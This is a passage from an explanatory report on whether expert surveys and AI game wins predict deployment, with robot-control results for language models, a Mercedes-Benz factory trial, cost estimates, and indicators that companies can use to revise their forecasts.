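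Forecasting closer to the event did not help much. Most of the researchers in the 2019 survey answered five or six months before Agent57 appeared, and they gave a 50% chance that such a program would exist by 2024. The forecast also depends on how analysts combine the answers. From the same 2016 answers about Atari, Grace's team calculated a date of early 2025, while Zhang and colleagues calculated late 2033.

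Levermore also scored all 32 tasks. By his count, AI had achieved 10, while the experts' answers implied about 9. He then calculated the experts' Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the task was achieved, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The experts scored 0.21, while someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

That is respectable but less impressive than it sounds. A person who gave every task the same 31% chance, the share that AI actually achieved, would have scored

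0.31 × 0.69 = 0.21

Nobody knew that share in advance, and Levermore rounded the forecasts in a way that counted against the experts. He found that shuffling their forecasts among the tasks raised the score to 0.31, which is worse, so they did have some idea of which tasks AI would master first. AI had advanced faster than they forecast in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

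The forecasts for mathematics were much further off. The 2016 group gave AI a 50% chance of routinely proving publishable theorems within 43 years. In October 2023, the 2,778 researchers surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) put the same milestone 22 years away. AI-written proofs have already beaten both forecasts.

Nobody can check the job forecasts yet, but researchers have revised them. In the 2025 journal version of that paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the forecast dates for automating the work of truck drivers, shop workers and surgeons were all later in the 2022 and 2023 surveys than in 2016. In the meantime, programs had reached new levels of play in Go, StarCraft II, Dota 2, poker and Stratego. The respondents were mostly different people, and they may have been reacting to slow progress on driverless vehicles.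 Still, there is little sign that years of game wins persuaded researchers that these jobs would be automated sooner.

Wording affects such forecasts at least as much as news does. The 2023 survey asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The combined forecast was about 70 years later when the question was about all occupations instead of all tasks, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing.

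A more basic problem for buyers is that these surveys asked about feasibility, not deployment. They counted a task as feasible when one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. For questions about jobs, they told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. A truck might be able to drive itself in 2027, but deployment could take years longer while a manufacturer, an insurer and a haulage firm agree on terms. A forecaster therefore has to add a deployment lag to any date from these surveys.

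Strong general views about AI are not a good basis for choosing between experts either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025's results about as well as people who expected it later.

### Language models that control robots

All the lags in the table come from programs that engineers trained for one game and then had to adapt or retrain for another job. General-purpose models may not need that stage, so the lags could be too long to use as forecasts for them.

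Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at a task, rather than millions of training games, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

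OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at three of the ten tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. At the other seven, it succeeded in 31 of 70 attempts, or 44%. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

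A buyer should therefore look at the result for the task most like the job and ignore the 61%. The conveyor result would encourage a car maker, while the laundry result would worry a hotel. The test is at level 0 because the robot was simulated. But five practice attempts is far less than the 45,000 years of play used to train OpenAI Five, and it answers the objection that a factory could never supply enough practice.

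*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the company tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. A humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, while a second Gemini model tracked the overall job. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

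This is almost exactly the car maker's application, and it puts the method at about level 3, confined real-world operation. But 凤凰网科技 notes that the company called the trial a proof of concept and did not disclose how long it lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line was running. The number of attempts affects how precisely the trial measures the success rate. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the 95% interval is 80% to 99.9%, but if it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the interval is 95% to 97%.

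Even if the 96% success rate is exact, one pick in 25 fails. A robot that made 500 picks in a shift would fail 20 times, and if each failure took someone two minutes to fix, the fixes would take 40 minutes of the shift. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether a wrong bracket only delays the line or ends up in a car.

Performance on other tasks was uneven but improving quickly. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model had a 93% success rate at closing a toolbox lid, compared with 0% for an earlier model. Between the same two models, the rate rose from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging cup and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

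### Whether the old lags still apply

The strongest evidence for shorter lags is the recent speed of improvement. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot tests into one index. The best system's odds of outscoring a fixed rival grew 2.4 times in the year to August 2026, then more than nine times in the next three months. On five tests that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in those same three months. Language models now hold the top two places.

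In one leading test on physical robots, the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Playground projects that this will rise to about nine in ten after another year at the pace since September, or to about one in four at the slower pace of the past two years.

Three months is a short time to base a trend on, especially since Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about a week apart, together account for about a fivefold increase. Playground also sells evaluations of robot models, so it benefits from interest in the field. Models built specifically for robots have stayed on the slower trend.

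Cost is another obstacle. A completed task now takes about 30 minutes and $115 in language model charges, or $230 an hour. In the optimistic projection, a task takes 3 minutes and costs $12, or $240 an hour. The robot would do much more per hour, but each hour would still cost far more than a warehouse worker's wages, not counting the robot itself. Lower model prices could change this quickly, so a buyer should redo the calculation every few months.

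Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. Their main example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They don't treat such delays as fixed, and want researchers to ask how testing could become faster. They also think that AI performs better on tasks where success is easy to verify than on open-ended ones, and that this gap is growing.

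Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the underlying view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but are still, in their view, normal technologies. Neither essay provides a set of measured lags, and the 2026 essay announces a research organisation founded on this view. But some of the earlier cases support the view. For example, Google's chip designers were slow to accept AlphaChip, and MD Anderson's new records system caused trouble for Watson.

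The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different parts of the lag. Suppose an application would once have taken seven years, four for technical development and three for contracts, safety checks, training and changes to the workplace. If general-purpose models cut the technical part to one year, the total falls to

1 + 3 = 4 years

The technical work is now four times as fast, but the lag is only 43% shorter. Further technical progress could save at most one more year.

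The main disagreement is whether better AI will also shorten the other three years. It might if robots can use existing bins and tools and follow spoken instructions, because factories would then have less to rebuild and fewer people to train. A better model does much less to speed up a trial that has to follow patients for two years, or to settle who pays when a robot injures someone.

Past lags between a game result and deployment are therefore probably too long to use as forecasts for software, or for low-risk physical work in places that one company controls. There is less reason to shorten them for hospitals or aircraft, where the delays were never mainly technical. A few more years of evidence should settle much of this. If companies turn trials like the one at Mercedes-Benz into paid, round-the-clock service within a year or so, the argument that organisations determine how fast deployment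 happens will look weaker, at least for factories.

### Better signs than a game win

Some observations are rare unless deployment is close, so they should change a forecast much more than a match score should. Any of them can still mislead a buyer who doesn't ask about the details.

| Indicator | What to ask for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unattended hours | Total hours, and the longest run, with nobody watching | Staff may be watching by video |
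| Intervention rate | How often people had to help, and for how long | The supplier may not count quick resets |
| Paid use | Customers who renewed at full price after a trial | The supplier may be covering most of the cost |
| Insurance | Who pays for damage and injury, and what the policy excludes | A large company may be carrying the risk itself |
| Regulatory approval | Which authority approved it, and under what conditions | Approval may cover safety but not usefulness |

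Unattended hours and interventions are the most useful measures early on, because they largely determine what a system costs to run. If a robot needs five minutes of help every two hours, one person could in theory look after 24 of them. If it needs five minutes of help every ten minutes, one person could look after only two, which saves the buyer little. A robot with a 96% success rate could fall into either case, depending on how many attempts it makes in an hour and how long each failure takes to fix.

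Paid use is stronger evidence than a free trial, but Watson for Oncology showed that it does not prove a product works. Renewals are better evidence than first sales. An insurer's terms are also useful because the insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. If an insurer refuses to cover a system, or requires a person to stand beside it, that is a warning however well the system performs in demonstrations.

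Approval matters most where the law requires it, as with medical devices and airliners. A factory may need only an ordinary machine-safety assessment to use a machine that sorts brackets inside a fenced area, so the lack of special approval means little there.

The car maker can now make rough estimates. For Ace's methods alone, it might lower the starting figure of 11% to about 5%, because applications that control machines have been slow to arrive and Sony has not aimed the project at factories. For any kind of robot, the Mercedes-Benz trial also counts as evidence, but so many details are missing that it should raise the odds by less than the sixfold increase in the illustration. If it triples the starting odds of 1 to 8 (one in nine, or 11%), they become 3 to 8, or 27%. A manager who expects robot models to keep improving as fast as they did this autumn could reasonably estimate 40%.

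The company should decide now what would change that figure. A contract signed by the end of 2027 for robots to work every shift, with a published intervention rate, would justify raising it well above 50%. If there have been more demonstrations by then but there is no paying customer, the estimate should fall back towards 10%. Another win at table tennis, even over the men's world champion, should hardly change it.
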